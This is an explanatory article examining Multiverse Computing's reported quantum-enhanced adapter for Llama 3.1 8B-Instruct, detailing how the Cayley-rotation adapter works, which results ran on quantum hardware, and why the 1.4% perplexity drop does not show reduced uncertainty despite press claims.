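# Multiverse Computing's quantum-enhanced Llama 3.1 8B: how much accuracy and uncertainty improved over the base model

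## What did Multiverse Computing report, and what was compared with what?

In May 2026 the Spanish software company Multiverse Computing reported that it had improved Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, Meta's publicly downloadable language model, by adding a small component that ran on a quantum computer. The component has 6,144 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, while Llama has about eight billion. With the component, the model's perplexity on WikiText, a test text made of Wikipedia articles, fell from 8.877 to 8.752, or about 1.4%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. The company also published two science questions, one in astronomy and one in biology, that Llama got wrong on its own and right with the component. On whole benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, accuracy stayed within one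 percentage point of the original model's.

Borja Aizpurua, Sukhbinder Singh, A. Kshetrimayum, S. S. Jahromi and Román Orús put their paper online on 7 May. Four days later, Multiverse Computing published an announcement for general readers, *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026).

Quantum computing is only part of Multiverse Computing's business. According to *Towards Intelligent Quantum Computers*, a set of workshop slides from June 2026 by Aizpurua Altuna (the same Aizpurua, with both surnames), the company started in San Sebastián in 2019, selling quantum computing to the finance industry, and its present business is making language models smaller. Its main product, CompactifAI, compresses models with tensor networks, a method that physicists developed for quantum systems. The method breaks up large tables of numbers and runs on ordinary computers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company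 had already released compressed versions of three Llama models.

The paper declares no competing interests, but Multiverse Computing (2026) identified Orús as a co-founder and its Chief Scientific Officer in a July funding announcement. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026), which calls Multiverse the largest quantum software company in Europe, reported a public investment of €107 million in June. According to Sifted's *Multiverse Computing targeting €500m round at unicorn valuation* (2026), the company had more than 100 customers and was seeking €500 million from investors. By September it was using quantum hardware as a selling point for a commercial coding model. The company explained in *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* that a later hybrid of language model and quantum circuits had generated part of the retraining data. The company therefore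 has a reason to describe the May measurements generously, though this doesn't make them wrong.

### Language models, adapters and qubits

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, the computer picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

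The model turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this version of Llama, and passes the list through 32 layers. Each layer combines the numbers with large tables of weights, which make up nearly all of the parameters, and passes the altered list to the next layer. Training sets these weights by running the model on a great deal of text and adjusting each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the actual next token more probable. Inference is using the finished model, when the weights no longer change. The distinction matters here because the quantum computer was used in only one of the two.

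Retraining eight billion weights is expensive, so people who want to change a model slightly often leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The technique isn't quantum, and engineers routinely use it on ordinary hardware. The adapter in the May paper sits inside a single layer of Llama. It splits the 4,096 numbers into groups of four and rotates each group by an amount learned in training, which makes 1,024 separate rotations, or blocks.

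The adapter handles numbers four at a time because two qubits can hold four numbers. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, but until then it can be in a superposition, a combination of the two that determines how probable each result is. Two qubits have four possible results (00, 01, 10 and 11), and their joint state consists of four numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared sizes are the probabilities of those results. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on the amplitudes. Each block of the adapter becomes one small circuit, which loads four numbers as amplitudes, rotates them and then measures the two qubits. IBM makes its qubits out of superconducting circuits.

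Measurement returns only one of the four readings and destroys the state, so a single run reveals very little about the amplitudes. The circuit must therefore be repeated from the beginning many times to count how often each reading appears. The team used 8,192 repetitions, or shots, per circuit, enough to estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Hardware errors add to this sampling error. An ordinary computer avoids both problems with a circuit this small. It multiplies four numbers by a 4×4 table and gets the answer, exact to many decimal places, in far less than a millionth of a second.

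### Three versions of one model

The May results therefore involve three versions of Llama, and much of the confusion about them comes from mistaking two of those versions for the same model.

The base model is Llama as Meta released it. The adapted model is Llama with the trained adapter inserted. It can run entirely on an ordinary computer, or a quantum processor (QPU) can do the 1,024 rotations while ordinary chips handle the other eight billion parameters. The QPU used was the 156-qubit ibm_basquecountry, part of the IBM Quantum System Two in San Sebastián.

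Comparing the base model directly with the adapted model run on the quantum processor mixes two effects. One is the effect of the adapter and its training, which can be isolated by comparing the base model with the adapted model computed classically. The other is the effect of the hardware, with its limited number of shots and qubit errors, which accounts for any difference between the classical and quantum runs of the adapted model. The processor carries out the same rotations as the classical calculation, but less exactly, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to add its own improvement.

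Here is which version produced which result.

| Result | Base model | Adapted model | Where the adapter ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 8.877 | 8.752 | Classical computer |
| The same, with simulated hardware errors | 8.877 | 8.759 | Classical computer imitating the quantum processor |
| Astronomy question | Wrong | Right | Quantum processor |
| Biology question | Wrong | Right | Quantum processor |
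| Accuracy on whole benchmarks | Reference point | Within one percentage point | The paper does not say; almost certainly a classical computer |

The top row is the most likely to surprise readers of the announcement, in which Multiverse Computing reported that perplexity fell from 8.877 to 8.752 and that the entire adapter computation ran on the QPU. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's methods section, where the team explain that computing perplexity over a large dataset takes too many resources on quantum hardware, so they simulated the effect of the processor's errors. That simulation gave 8.759, while the announced 8.752 came from a calculation without the noise that all real quantum processors have.

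The team confused the matter by stating in a caption that all the Llama perplexity results use the ibm_basquecountry backend. That can't be literally true, because the results under that caption include one for the base model, which has no quantum part to run, and one from the simulation.

The paper's timing figures are also more consistent with the methods section. One of the longer Llama answers took 1,328 circuits and about 264 minutes on the quantum processor. At 16 circuits per token, that is 83 tokens, at a little over three minutes each. A text of only 10,000 tokens would have taken about three weeks.

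The same arithmetic is why the bottom row includes the words "almost certainly". The team name their benchmarking software (the lm-evaluation-harness, a standard package) and say that they gave the models no worked examples, but they do not name the machine they used. Running thousands of questions through the quantum processor would have been remarkable, and they would probably have mentioned it.

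The two science questions, by contrast, were run on a quantum processor. Aizpurua Altuna says in the slides that some questions the original model got wrong came out right "in the quantum inference". The announcement gives the base model's answers and the quantum run's answers, but none from the adapted model computed classically. A reader of the announcement alone can't tell whether the quantum processor contributed to the corrections or whether the adapter would have produced them without it. The second seems much more likely, given how little the simulated errors changed the perplexity.

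### What the press made of it

The idea that the model became less uncertain comes from a Live Science news report, *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*. The report begins by describing a method to reduce "uncertainty" in AI systems and, a paragraph later, introduces perplexity as the quantity measured. Multiverse Computing's announcement mentions perplexity but not uncertainty.

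"Uncertainty" is defensible as a loose description of perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a text. But perplexity counts only the probability of the word that actually came next, so a model that puts 90% on the wrong word scores very badly even though its prediction was confident. A fall in perplexity means that the model gave the real next words a higher probability on average. Most people would not understand that as an AI system becoming less uncertain, and the May figures contain no separate measurement of how confident the model's predictions were.

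Live Science also reported increased accuracy, and said the hybrid model could answer "several" questions that the base model could not. There are two published examples. Accuracy on whole benchmarks hardly changed, so it would be wrong to conclude from the article that the model had become generally more reliable.

The scientists trained the model on a classical computer, so the more serious error is Live Science's headline, which says they trained it on an IBM quantum computer. Aizpurua Altuna wrote in the June slides, "The circuit is trained classically, only inference on quantum". The Live Science article also says the training was classical and quotes Aizpurua saying so. Someone other than the article's author may have written the headline.

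Training on the quantum processor would not have been feasible anyway. The team trained the Llama adapter on one pass through about two billion tokens, which would have taken roughly twelve thousand years at three minutes per token.

Other outlets made similar mistakes. The French site Techno-Science.net opened *Ce que donne une IA sur puce quantique est spectaculaire* (2026) with a model that had undergone "partial training" on a quantum computer, then explained a few paragraphs later that a classical computer had trained the adapters beforehand. ForkLog's headline, *IBM Enhances AI Model with Quantum Processor*, credited IBM, which provided the hardware, but the article correctly attributed the work to Multiverse Computing and the training to classical computers.

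The boldest version came in September, when Parker (2026) wrote in *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* that the adapters perform their operations in a way that classical chips "cannot directly imitate". This is wrong for this adapter. The team say in the paper that its two-qubit circuits can be simulated classically, and they present the quantum run as a demonstration that the hardware can do the job, without claiming a computational advantage. Classical chips trained the adapter and had to compute its rotations for every one of those two billion tokens. Parker concedes later in the article that a classical simulator can mimic a small quantum circuit.

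Multiverse Computing added an adapter to Llama and kept all of the model's original weights. Its announcement is confusing because it opens by saying that a quantum component had "replaced" a portion of the language model, and only mentions adding an adapter in the next paragraph. Replacement is harder, and the company tried it later in the year. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) removed eight consecutive layers from a different model, which had 30 billion parameters, and put a single quantum module in their place. They claim no quantum advantage for that either.

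## How does the adapter change the model's computation?

The adapter changes one calculation in one of Llama's 32 layers. It slightly adjusts the numbers that go into the value projection, one of that layer's tables of weights.

A token's list of 4,096 numbers is its activation vector. In the attention part of a layer, the model multiplies this vector by three tables to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to give each of those tokens a weight. It then adds up their values, which are the information the tokens contribute, in proportion to the weights. The adapter changes only the values in the seventh attention layer, so every token in that layer still gets the same weight as in the base model. Later layers receive slightly different input, though, so the change can affect their computation too.

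The value projection turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, which is 128 numbers for each of eight key/value heads (separate sets of keys and values). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists eight key/value heads for this size of model, and *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient inference, gives 128 numbers per head. The adapter also has 1,024 blocks, but the match is a coincidence, because the number of blocks is 4,096 divided by four.

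With the adapter in place, the calculation is:

y = W(|Qx| · sgn x)

Here x is the activation vector, Q is the rotation the team trained, and W is Meta's original value projection, which stays frozen. The bars take the absolute value of each number, sgn x lists the signs the numbers had before the rotation, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The result y is the list of 1,024 values.

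The adapter rotates each slice of four neighbouring numbers, replaces the resulting signs with the original ones, and passes the result to W. Numbers from different slices don't mix until they reach W. There is no reason to expect the four numbers in a slice to be related, because the order of the 4,096 positions in a model like Llama is arbitrary. Shuffling the positions and rearranging the weight tables to match would give the same model.

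### The rotation

Four numbers can be the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. A rotation moves the point around the origin without changing its distance from it, which is the square root of the sum of the four squares. The hardware requires this restriction because the squared amplitudes of two qubits always add up to one. A circuit can therefore rotate the point given by the four amplitudes but can't change its distance from the origin.

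Training a rotation directly is awkward. A 4×4 table has 16 entries, and if a training step nudges each of them a little, the table generally stops being a rotation. The usual way around this is to train a different set of numbers, from which a formula always produces a rotation. The adapter uses a formula that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1846:

Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹

I is the identity, the table that leaves every vector unchanged, and ⁻¹ means the inverse. K is a skew-symmetric table, in which every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal:

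```
 0    a    b    c
−a    0    d    e
−b   −d    0    f
−c   −e   −f    0
```

The diagonal entries have to be zero, since zero is the only number equal to its own negative. That leaves six free numbers per block, one for each pair of coordinates. The adapter has 1,024 blocks, so it has 6,144 parameters in total.

Q preserves the length of any slice x. To see why, let u = (I + K/2)⁻¹x. Then x = u + Ku/2, and the formula for Q gives Qx = u − Ku/2. Because K is skew-symmetric, Ku is at right angles to u (the terms of their dot product cancel in pairs). By Pythagoras, x and Qx therefore both have squared length |u|² + |Ku|²/4.

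When K is zero, Q is the identity and the altered model behaves exactly like the original, which makes zero a convenient place to start training. *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (Aizpurua, Lorén and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on a smaller model, uses this starting point.

*Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio, 2019) explains that such formulas are useful because they turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard training software can handle. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio prefer a different formula to Cayley's because his can't quite produce a half-turn. A rotation of 90 degrees in one plane needs an entry of 2 in K, 170 degrees needs about 23, and at 180 degrees the entry becomes infinite. This is a drawback in general, but it hardly matters for an adapter whose rotations are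 small.

An earlier, purely classical method used the same kind of blocks. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) applies them to an image generator, and its formula gives 6,144 parameters for Llama's dimensions.

### A worked example

Take the slice x = (3, −0.5, 2, 1), and a K in which only one pair of entries is nonzero: 0.2 in the first row and second column, and −0.2 in its mirror position. The third and fourth numbers then stay where they are. For the other two, Cayley's formula gives

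```
0.9802   −0.1980
0.1980    0.9802
```

which is a rotation of about 11 degrees. The new first number is 0.9802 × 3 + 0.1980 × 0.5, or 3.040. The new second number is 0.1980 × 3 − 0.9802 × 0.5, or 0.104. So Qx is about (3.040, 0.104, 2, 1). The squares add up to 14.25 before and after.

The rotation has changed the sign of the second number, so the sign rule restores the original minus sign and keeps the size, 0.104. The value projection therefore receives (3.040, −0.104, 2, 1) rather than the slice that the rotation produced.

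A real block has six nonzero parameters, but the size of this rotation is realistic. The team found that the trained Llama adapter is mostly the identity, with a weight of about 0.95, where 1 would mean no change. By a rough calculation, that corresponds to turning a typical slice by about 18 degrees, with typical entries in K a little under 0.2.

### Why the signs are a problem

Measurement gives only the squares of the amplitudes, and squaring removes the sign. In the example, the software first scales the slice to length one and keeps the original length, 3.775, in ordinary memory. After the rotation, the four readings have probabilities of about 64.8%, 0.1%, 28.1% and 7.0%. Taking square roots and multiplying by 3.775 recovers the sizes 3.040, 0.104, 2 and 1, but not their signs, because the probabilities would be the same if any of the numbers were negative.

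Extra measurements could in principle recover the relative signs, but they would require more circuits. An ordinary computer could also work out the signs by doing the rotation itself, but that would make the quantum processor unnecessary. The team instead reused the signs of the input, which needs no extra circuits.

This guess is usually right, because a small rotation rarely changes the sign of a large number. It goes wrong when a small number is next to a large one, as in the example. The rule also makes the adapter's output jump when an input crosses zero. If the second number in the example were 0.001 instead of −0.5, the adapter would turn it into 0.595. If it were −0.001, the adapter would turn it into −0.593. A plain rotation would give nearly the same output for both.

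The sign rule also prevents an engineer from merging the adapter into the model's weights on an ordinary computer, because no single table of weights can reproduce the rule. Without it, the engineer could multiply W by Q once, store the result in place of W, and discard the adapter. The new table would be the same size as the old one, and running the model would take no extra computation. In the companion paper, Aizpurua and colleagues define the adapter without the sign rule, as a plain rotation followed by W. So the May adapter has an extra step that exists only to suit the quantum hardware.

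To test how much the signs matter to the model, the team used SmolLM2, a small language model they had compressed from 135 million parameters to about 95 million. They put adapters in nine of its layers and measured perplexity on WikiText.

| Version of the small model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 35.31 |
| Adapter, all outputs made positive | 42.47 |
| The same, with sizes estimated from simulated shots | 41.49 |
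| Adapter, input's signs reused | 35.05 |
| The same, with sizes estimated from 8,192 simulated shots | 35.10 |
| Full adapter | 34.86 |

Losing the signs raises perplexity by about 20%, which is unsurprising because roughly half of a typical activation vector is negative. Reusing the input's signs eliminates that increase and makes the model slightly better than with no adapter. The bottom row is probably the version trained with the sign rule from the start, though the team describes it only briefly. With 1,024 shots, perplexity was 35.83, worse than with no adapter, so using too few shots can cancel the benefit.

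The table has no row with the correct signs, as an ordinary computer would calculate them. The closest result comes from a larger experiment on the same small model, with adapters on all 210 projections. There, 4×4 blocks reached 34.73 as plain rotations and 34.68 with the sign rule. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the baseline varies from 35.21 to 35.31 between the paper's tables. The similar scores do suggest that the sign rule is harmless for blocks of this size, as long as training accounts for it.

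The team published no such test for Llama. The sign rule probably works there too, because the trained rotations are small, but this is an extrapolation from a model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

### How the team trained it

Training adjusted only the entries of the K tables, in whatever direction reduced the error in Llama's predictions.

The team define that error, the loss, as a weighted sum:

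loss = 2.0 × cross-entropy + 0.1 × distillation

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the same kind of average, taken per word in the WikiText test. So training directly lowered perplexity, the measure in the headline result, although on different text.

Distillation compares the model with a second model, the teacher. A text shows only which word came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words were plausible. The distillation term grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. Before comparing them, the team flattens both sets of probabilities somewhat, using a temperature of 1.5, which gives unlikely words more influence.

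The team names a teacher only for the small-model study, where it was the original SmolLM2 before compression. That model can't have taught Llama in the same way, because the two divide text into different tokens. The most likely teacher for the Llama adapter is the base model itself. If so, the distillation term would start at zero and mildly discourage the adapter from changing the model's predictions too much. The team may also have left out distillation for Llama or used a larger model. A larger teacher would be more of a concern, because part of the improvement could then have come from that model's knowledge. With a coefficient of 0.1 against 2.0, the effect would probably be small, but the paper should have specified the teacher, if any.

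The two billion tokens of training text came from public datasets. Web pages selected for educational value make up 58% of the text (38% from FineWeb-Edu and 20% from DCLM-Edu), and English Wikipedia makes up 22%. Chat and instruction data account for 10%, mathematics for 6%, synthetic textbook-style text for 2%, and reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD and BoolQ for the remaining 2%. The Wikipedia share matters because WikiText comes from the same source.

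The small model's adapters went through this mixture three times, and Llama's went through it once. Each training step for Llama used about 128 passages of 4,096 tokens, or roughly half a million tokens, so the whole run took about 3,800 steps. That is more than 300,000 tokens for each adapter parameter, so the adapter seems unlikely to have memorised much of the text. But training could easily have adjusted its six thousand parameters to make a certain style of text generally more likely.

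### Why the seventh layer?

Llama has seven projections in each of its 32 layers, which makes 224 possible places for an adapter. The team ranked candidate locations by a score, which was higher where the weight table was compatible with a rotation in small blocks and where the loss responded strongly to the adapter's parameters at the start of training. The score also depended on how much of the signal the adapter could capture, and it was lower for layers close to either end of the model. Value projections in roughly the first half of the model ranked near the top, along with two of the projections in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately.

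The team then examined about 10 to 15 candidate layers in Llama more closely by removing blocks and randomising weights. Adapting several of these layers made perplexity on WikiText worse, but the seventh value projection was one of the few that improved it.

If an adapter starts from the identity, training should improve the model or leave it roughly unchanged, so it is a little odd that an adapter can make the model worse. Some adapters may have improved predictions on the training mixture but worsened them on WikiText. Or the team may never have fully trained the rejected candidates, and judged them by the cruder experiments with removed blocks and random weights. The paper's description fits either explanation.

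The more important problem is that the team seem to have used WikiText both to choose the layer and to measure the improvement. If someone tries a dozen layers and keeps one that does well on a particular text, part of its advantage may be specific to that text. The standard precaution is to choose the layer on one text and measure the gain on another. Readers can't tell how much using the same text for both inflated the 1.4%, because the team did not publish the perplexities of the layers they rejected.

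## How far did perplexity fall, and did the model become less uncertain?

Perplexity is based on the probability, p, that a model gives to the word that actually comes next in a text. That word's surprisal is −ln p, measured in nats. It is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 6.9 when p is 0.001.

Averaging the surprise over a text of N words gives the cross-entropy used in the adapter's training, and from that the perplexity:

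cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(cross-entropy)

Suppose a text has only three words, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The surprises are 0.105, 0.105 and 6.908, which average 2.37, so the perplexity is 10.7. A model that split its probability evenly among 11 words every time would have almost the same perplexity, even though the first model gave two of the words a high probability and was badly wrong about the third.

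Perplexity is also one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. In the example, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 9.3%, because a single very low probability greatly reduces the geometric mean.

Llama predicts tokens, which are sometimes only parts of words, so perplexity can be measured per token or per word. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) reports it per word. The software used, the lm-evaluation-harness, adds up the surprise of all the tokens and divides by the number of words, meaning stretches of text between spaces. If Llama splits a word into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the word's surprise is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61 nats, the same as for a one-token word with a probability of 0.2. WikiText puts spaces around most punctuation marks,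 so a comma usually counts as a word too.

The percentage drop in perplexity depends on whether it is measured per word or per byte (roughly one character). PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, published both measures on WikiText for two versions of a compressed model. The second version's perplexity was 16.8% lower per word (19.403 versus 23.316) but only 3.5% lower per byte (1.785 versus 1.850). By the same conversion, the Llama adapter's 1.4% drop would be about 0.3% per byte.

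### What the fall amounts to

Perplexity fell from 8.877 to 8.752, which lowers the average surprise by 0.014 nats per word, from 2.183 to 2.169. The geometric mean probability the model assigns to the right word rises from 11.27% to 11.43%.

The rounded figures give a 1.41% fall in perplexity. The paper reports 1.43%, which is what you get by dividing the drop by the new perplexity instead of the old one.

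An average gain of 0.014 nats could have come about in very different ways. Every word in WikiText might have become 1.4% more probable, or one word in a hundred might have become four times as probable while the rest stayed the same. Slightly better guesses about Wikipedia's punctuation and headings could produce the same score as better knowledge of facts.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's perplexity on a correct and an incorrect text, then checks how much of the difference comes from the few tokens that should account for it. The May paper has no such breakdown, so nobody outside the team can tell which words the adapter helped the model predict.

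The size of the fall can be judged against the effects of quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory and usually makes predictions a little worse. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) measured several quantized versions of the same Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*. PyTorch's *Quantized Inference* (2026) gives word-level scores, also from the lm-evaluation-harness, for the non-Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions.

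| Change to the model | Perplexity on WikiText | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, adapter added | 8.877 → 8.752 | −1.4% |
| Instruct, weights in about 5 bits | 8.87 → 8.99 | +1.4% |
| Instruct, 8-bit floating point | 8.87 → 9.04 | +1.9% |
| Instruct, 4-bit integers (GPTQ method) | 8.87 → 9.30 | +4.8% |
| Non-Instruct, weights as 8-bit integers | 7.332 → 7.345 | +0.2% |
| Non-Instruct, 8-bit floating point | 7.332 → 7.420 | +1.2% |
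| Non-Instruct, 4-bit floating point (NVFP4) | 7.332 → 8.446 | +15.2% |

So the adapter improves perplexity by about as much as storing the weights in five bits worsens it. People who run models on their own computers routinely accept that loss because they rarely notice it. In PyTorch's tests, the 8-bit floating-point version did no worse than the original on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning (73.9% against 73.8%).

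The table also shows that the non-Instruct version does much better, with a perplexity of 7.33 against almost 8.9 for the Instruct version. Differences in how people ran the tests may explain part of that gap, but its direction is normal. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, part of the documentation for a popular program that runs language models, explains that further training typically raises a model's perplexity even though people rate its output more highly. Meta's training to make Llama a better assistant apparently also made it worse at predicting encyclopedia articles.

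In nats, the adapter closes less than a tenth of that gap. It does improve the model's predictions of Wikipedia text, though Wikipedia also supplied about a fifth of the adapter's training text. The non-Instruct version predicts Wikipedia much better still, but hardly anyone would choose it to answer questions.

### How secure is the number?

The May paper gives no confidence interval for the Llama result. An interval would show how much the score might change with a different sample of text. The paper also doesn't report repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Repeated runs would show how much the score depends on chance in training the adapter.

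The company's November study of a 30-billion-parameter model gives some idea of how uncertain the May figures might be. Amoussou and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.672 for the unmodified model on WikiText, with a 95% interval from 8.417 to 8.935, or about 3% either way. An interval of the same relative width around Llama's 8.877 would run from about 8.62 to 9.15, which easily includes 8.752.

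Most of the 3% reflects which passages happened to be in the test, because some passages are harder to predict than others. The base model and the adapted model read the same passages, so much of that variation cancels when they are compared. When Amoussou and colleagues compared versions of their own module this way, the intervals on WikiText extended only about 0.02 to 0.03 either side of the difference. If Llama is similar, a fall of 0.125 is far too large to be explained by the choice of test passages.

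The effect of the training seed is harder to judge by analogy. In the November study, retraining the main module with other seeds gave perplexities from 9.230 to 9.387, a wider range than the adapter's entire gain. But that module replaced eight deleted layers, while the adapter makes small rotations in an intact model. Much less can go wrong with such small changes, so the adapter's results should vary less. Measuring how much less would require training it again with other seeds.

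In their weight-clustering paper, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús measured the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct at 8.64 with the lm-evaluation-harness and 8.87 with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. The May paper lists the lm-evaluation-harness as its tool, but its baseline of 8.877 looks like the vLLM figure. This need not be a mistake, since the harness can run models through vLLM, and versions and settings change. But the two scores for the same model differ by 0.23, nearly twice the gain from the adapter. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús warn that absolute scores are comparable only within one set-up.

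Such differences are common. PyTorch's page gives 7.332 for the non-Instruct Llama in one table and 7.713 in another. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), a paper on removing weights from models, lists 5.84 for the same model, probably because it calculates perplexity per token instead of per word. Perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the model can see, since a word at the start of a passage is harder to predict than one with a thousand words before it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* recommends moving a window along the text in overlapping steps so that most words have plenty of context.

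The adapter's gain is therefore only meaningful if the team measured 8.877 and 8.752 in the same way. They probably did, since they describe one set-up for all their benchmarks. That set-up also seems to have been fairly stable, because the paper reports a perplexity for the unmodified SmolLM2, the small model, of 24.10 in one place and 24.19 in another. A proportional discrepancy for Llama would be about 0.03, a quarter of the gain.

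The adapted model probably does predict WikiText better than the base model. The size of the improvement is less certain, mainly because the team seem to have used WikiText when choosing where to put the adapter.

### Did the model become less uncertain?

People who call a model uncertain can mean at least four things, and perplexity is the least natural of them.

| Measure | What it captures | Reported for the adapted Llama? |
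|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How probable the model found the words that actually came next | Yes |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probabilities | No |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | No |
| Consistency | Whether the model repeats an answer when asked again | For two questions |

Entropy is the closest to the everyday meaning. For a single prediction it is

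entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

where the q's are the probabilities the model gives to all the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model puts everything on one token, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The right answer doesn't appear in the formula. Perplexity, by contrast, depends only on the probability of the right answer.

For this reason, perplexity can fall while a model becomes less certain. For example, a model choosing between two words might give the right one a probability of 0.05 and the wrong one 0.95. The surprise is 3.0 nats and the entropy is 0.20, so the model is confident and wrong. If training moves both probabilities to 0.5, the surprise falls to 0.69 nats and perplexity on this word falls from 20 to 2, but the entropy rises to 0.69, the maximum for two options. In this case the added uncertainty is an improvement, because the model was previously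 confident in the wrong word.

Measuring entropy on WikiText would have taken the team almost no extra work, because Llama already calculates the whole list of probabilities at every token. They could also have compared average entropy with average surprise. The two are equal for a perfectly calibrated model, so a model whose average surprise is well above its average entropy is overconfident.

Researchers usually measure calibration on questions with known answers. They group the model's answers into bands of confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with more weight given to bands with more answers. The team could have calculated it from the probabilities the adapted model gave the four options on each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test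 in 57 subjects, but they report only accuracy.

Perplexity does respond to calibration, but it mixes it with accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, make this precise for a simple case. A model answers questions with two options and is equally confident every time. If it is right a fraction a of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of c, then

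log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Putting in some numbers shows how the two quantities interact.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 0.76 | 2.15 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| C | 80% | 99% | 0.93 | 2.53 |

Models A and B could give exactly the same answers, but B has 14% lower perplexity because it is less confident and its confidence matches its accuracy. C gets more questions right than either, but it has the worst perplexity because it assigns only 1% probability to the right answer whenever it makes a mistake.

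Llama's adapter could have had the same effect as the change from A to B. Instruction training often leaves models overconfident, and training on two billion tokens of ordinary text might make their predictions less confident. The adapter might equally have made Llama more confident and more often right. A perplexity of 8.752 is consistent with either outcome, so there is no evidence that the model became either less or more uncertain.

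Measuring consistency requires asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how the software picks each token. The team did this for the two published science questions and reported how often each model answered correctly. Consistency can mislead, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent.

Live Science went a little further than the word "uncertainty", saying that a system with high perplexity is mathematically more likely to produce erratic outputs. Perplexity on WikiText measures how well a model predicts text that other people wrote, and only indirectly indicates what the model will write itself. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good writing. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a separate language model to score a handful of generated texts. A text that repeated itself had one of the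 lowest perplexities, and a well-formed text containing the unusual phrase a "carrot" sound had the highest.

Like Live Science, researchers sometimes use "uncertainty" loosely. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) describes perplexity as reflecting a model's uncertainty about upcoming tokens, but its results support distinguishing the two ideas. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to have lower perplexity on deliberately ambiguous Chinese sentences, yet the language models in the study showed little awareness of the ambiguity. A reader should be uncertain about what an ambiguous sentence means, and low perplexity doesn't show whether the model is.

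### Does lower perplexity mean better answers?

A much lower perplexity often does mean a more capable model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that much of what modern AI can do comes from predicting text well, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code.

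That later stage matters a great deal. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares downloadable reasoning models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, the index rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best downloadable models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came without a drop in perplexity.

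The adapter's improvement of 0.014 nats looks rather good compared with OpenAI's published record. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The adapter's improvement would equal about eight months of progress at the old rate, or one month at the new one.

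But the comparison is weak, because an equal fall in perplexity needn't bring an equal gain in ability. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, perhaps per token, and got its gains from training whole new models, which improved at many things. The Llama adapter adjusts 6,144 numbers and was trained on text much like the test text.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can have very low perplexity and still give a wrong answer. They consider a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer (the type of network Llama uses) can copy some endless pattern correctly and with complete confidence, there are other strings, increasingly similar to that pattern, that it copies wrongly even as its log-perplexity on them approaches zero.

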